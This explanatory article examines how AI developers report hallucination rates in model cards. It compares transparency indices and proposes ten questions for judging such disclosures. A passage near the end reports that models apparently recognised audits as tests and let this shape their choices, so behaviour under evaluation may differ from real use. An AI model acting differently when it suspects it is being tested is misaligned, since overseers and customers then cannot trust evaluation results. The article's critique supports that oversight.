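The law lets developers decide what to publish about factual errors, so much of the pressure on them comes from researchers who grade their documents. The best-known of these efforts is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering training data, labour, computing power, model testing and use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025, when IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

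Some of that fall reflects a harder test. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and assessed a partly different group of companies, so the averages, like OpenAI's changing hallucination rates, aren't directly comparable. But Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, which are large falls even for a revised test. Companies earn credit on the index for reporting evaluations of a model's capabilities and risks in general, so they can score well without publishing a hallucination rate.

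The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, appeared in the same month and had xAI among its top scorers, while the index put xAI last. Some of the difference comes from the weights. The Atlas gave 45 of its 100 points to critical risks and safety evaluation, which xAI covers in its model cards, and 15 to training data. The Atlas also relied on automated grading, whereas the index's researchers assessed each company themselves and gave it a chance to respond.

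The Atlas scores how detailed a disclosure is, but not whether its figures can be interpreted, so a developer could earn the top mark for hallucinations by writing several paragraphs about a rate it never defines. Mamirov and colleagues also took their legal baseline from Annex IV of the EU AI Act, the documentation list for high-risk systems. This is an odd choice for chatbots, because general-purpose models have their own list in Annex XI.

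Their practical suggestions are more useful than the scores. They found 947 different section names in 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and in the documents of five leading companies, including 97 names for information about how to use a model. They propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that developers should report for every important model, both as machine-readable data and in a PDF. If a developer published its shares of correct, wrong and declined answers this way, readers would not have to estimate them from a chart, and software could compare each new release with the last.

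In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) address the harder problem of recording how each score was produced. (Their proposal is separate from the similarly named *EvalCards*.) The paper's many contributors include Anka Reuel and Michael Hardy, who complained in Fortune about details missing from the GPT-6 Astra card. The team reviewed 52 papers on testing AI, interviewed 12 people who produce or use test results, and built a public tool that gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

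The tool labels each score with its metric, exact test and source instead of just the name of a test. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. AA-Omniscience results need the same detail, because a news article could give either a net score or a hallucination rate as a model's "AA-Omniscience score".

The tool then flags missing settings and gaps in the documentation, and shows who reported each result and whether different reports agree. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on reply length, was missing from 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' entries included none. This may partly reflect where the tool gets its data, since a developer could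 have described a setting in a passage that nobody had entered into the database. Even so, nobody could have repeated the developers' tests from the database alone.

Of the pairings of a model with a test, 98.2% had a result from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The 14-point gap between Anthropic's and Artificial Analysis' net scores for the same underlying Claude model is therefore not an isolated case. Readers who see a figure from only one source should assume that a second tester might well get a different one.

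This approach can't fully solve two problems from earlier system cards. OpenAI reported two hallucination rates for o3 on SimpleQA, possibly because it had tested two versions of the model. The tool tries to match different names for a model, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", but it can't recover the version if the developer never stated it. Results that a developer measured but withheld are even harder to find, because the tool has nothing to collect. Reuel and colleagues' framework includes preregistration, in which a developer states in advance which tests it will run, but their tool leaves that to separate registries. If Anthropic had registered its missing-attachment test before testing Mythos 5.1, readers would know whether it ran the test and left out the result, or never ran it.

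### Ten questions to ask

The following questions are enough for a reader to work out what the rate in a single hallucination section means and how far to rely on it, without building a database. Developers can also use them as a checklist of what to include.

1. What questions or conversations did the developer use, and can outsiders see them?
2. How many were there?
3. What is the rate a share of, and how often did the model decline to answer?
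4. Could the model search the web or use other tools?
5. Who or what graded the replies, and how often did people agree with the grader?
6. Which version of the model did the developer test, at which reasoning setting, and do customers get the same one?
7. What is the margin of error?
8. How did the previous model do on the same test, and have any tests from its card disappeared?
9. Does the developer say where the new model got worse?
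10. Does a change log show what the developer has altered since publication?

The table applies them to the factual hallucination sections of two cards from September 2026, and to the general notes that govern those sections. The Claude card covers Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 has since succeeded. "Not stated" means not stated in the text, since both companies put their main results in charts.

| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 |
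|---|---|---|
| 1. Test | **Partly.** ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The source is clear, but the conversations are private. | **Yes.** The public part of AA-Omniscience, which anyone can run. |
| 2. Number of items | **No.** Not stated. | **No.** Not stated for this test, though the section gives 904 prompts for MASK. |
| 3. Denominator | **Partly.** The share of replies with any error, and whether a reply repeats the flagged error. No share of declined answers. | **Yes.** Correct, incorrect and declined answers, with a net score of 0.57. |
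| 4. Search setting | **No.** Not stated. | **Yes.** No web search or other source of knowledge. |
| 5. Grader | **No.** Not stated. | **No.** Three possible grades, but no named grader or check by people. |
| 6. Model version | **Partly.** A general note warns that figures for older models may come from later versions. The results cover several reasoning settings, but the text gives no dated version. | **Partly.** The final version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards. Reasoning setting not stated. |
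| 7. Uncertainty | **No.** Not stated. | **Partly.** The gap from Mythos 5 is "within error bars", but the text doesn't give their size. |
| 8. Predecessor | **Yes.** GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, which OpenAI also used in Sol's card. | **Partly.** Mythos 5 on the same test, but several tests from its card have gone. |
| 9. Regressions | **None to admit.** OpenAI reports improvement on both measures. | **Yes.** More wrong answers and less honesty under pressure, both in the executive summary. |
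| 10. Change log | **Yes.** Six dated entries, though not every entry gives the old figures. | **No log.** None is needed if Anthropic hasn't changed the card. |

Anthropic's section covers more of the questions, but its test is further from ordinary use. If OpenAI stated its results in full, its test would be more useful to a company that wants to know whether a new model will stop repeating mistakes its staff have complained about. Someone building a reference tool without web search would learn more from Anthropic's test.

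OpenAI's most important omission is the search setting, because without it readers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra could look up the disputed facts. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI explains that it ran its deception tests without the standing instructions its products use to discourage deception, so readers know that customers may see less deception than the tests found. A similar sentence about search in the hallucination section would answer the fourth question.

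Anthropic gives readers a useful warning that the drop in net score could be chance, but without the number of questions they can't judge how large a change the test would have detected. For a net score N, with n questions and a share T that the model tried to answer, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √((T − N²) ÷ n)

If Mythos 5.1 tried to answer 93% of the questions, a net score of 0.57 would have a margin of error of about 6 points on a test with 600 questions and 2 points on one with 6,000. On the smaller test, a real decline of three or four points could easily be mistaken for noise.

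Anthropic also does not report how Fable 5.1's safeguards, and the handover to older Opus models, affect its factual accuracy. It ran about 720 simulated investigations per model with the safeguards and handover switched on, and found that the handover made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. It could run the factual questions the same way and publish the results with and without the safeguards and handover.

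A reader can't interpret a rate at all without knowing the test, the denominator and the previous model's result. To judge whether a difference between two models is real, the reader also needs the number of items, the margin of error and the grader. A buyer comparing companies should check the search setting and the grader first, because those are the most likely to differ.

A developer can answer all ten questions and still publish a rate that customers won't see in practice, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the Mythos 5.2 card and criticises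 Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a trivia quiz still has to know the answer, so the effect on closed-book accuracy is probably small, although the model might decline to answer more often. The effect could be larger in simulated office work, where a model that suspects a test may report a missing file it would otherwise ignore. Developers should compare results from simulated work with a sample of real work before presenting them as evidence about the product.

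A complete disclosure doesn't have to be long. This one, for an imaginary model, answers all ten questions, and its figures are invented:

> We tested Model B (version of 12 August) and its predecessor, Model A (version of 3 May), on 2,000 private conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. We used the versions customers get, with the default reasoning setting and web search on. At least one false claim appeared in 31% of Model B's replies, compared with 38% of Model A's. The margin of error is about two points for each. Model B declined to answer in 6% of conversations and Model A in 3%. A separate AI model with web search graded the replies, and people agreed with it on 88% of a random sample of 400. With search off, more of Model B's replies contained a false claim than Model A's (52% compared with 47%). We have kept every test from Model A's card. We published these figures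 on 1 September and have not changed them since.
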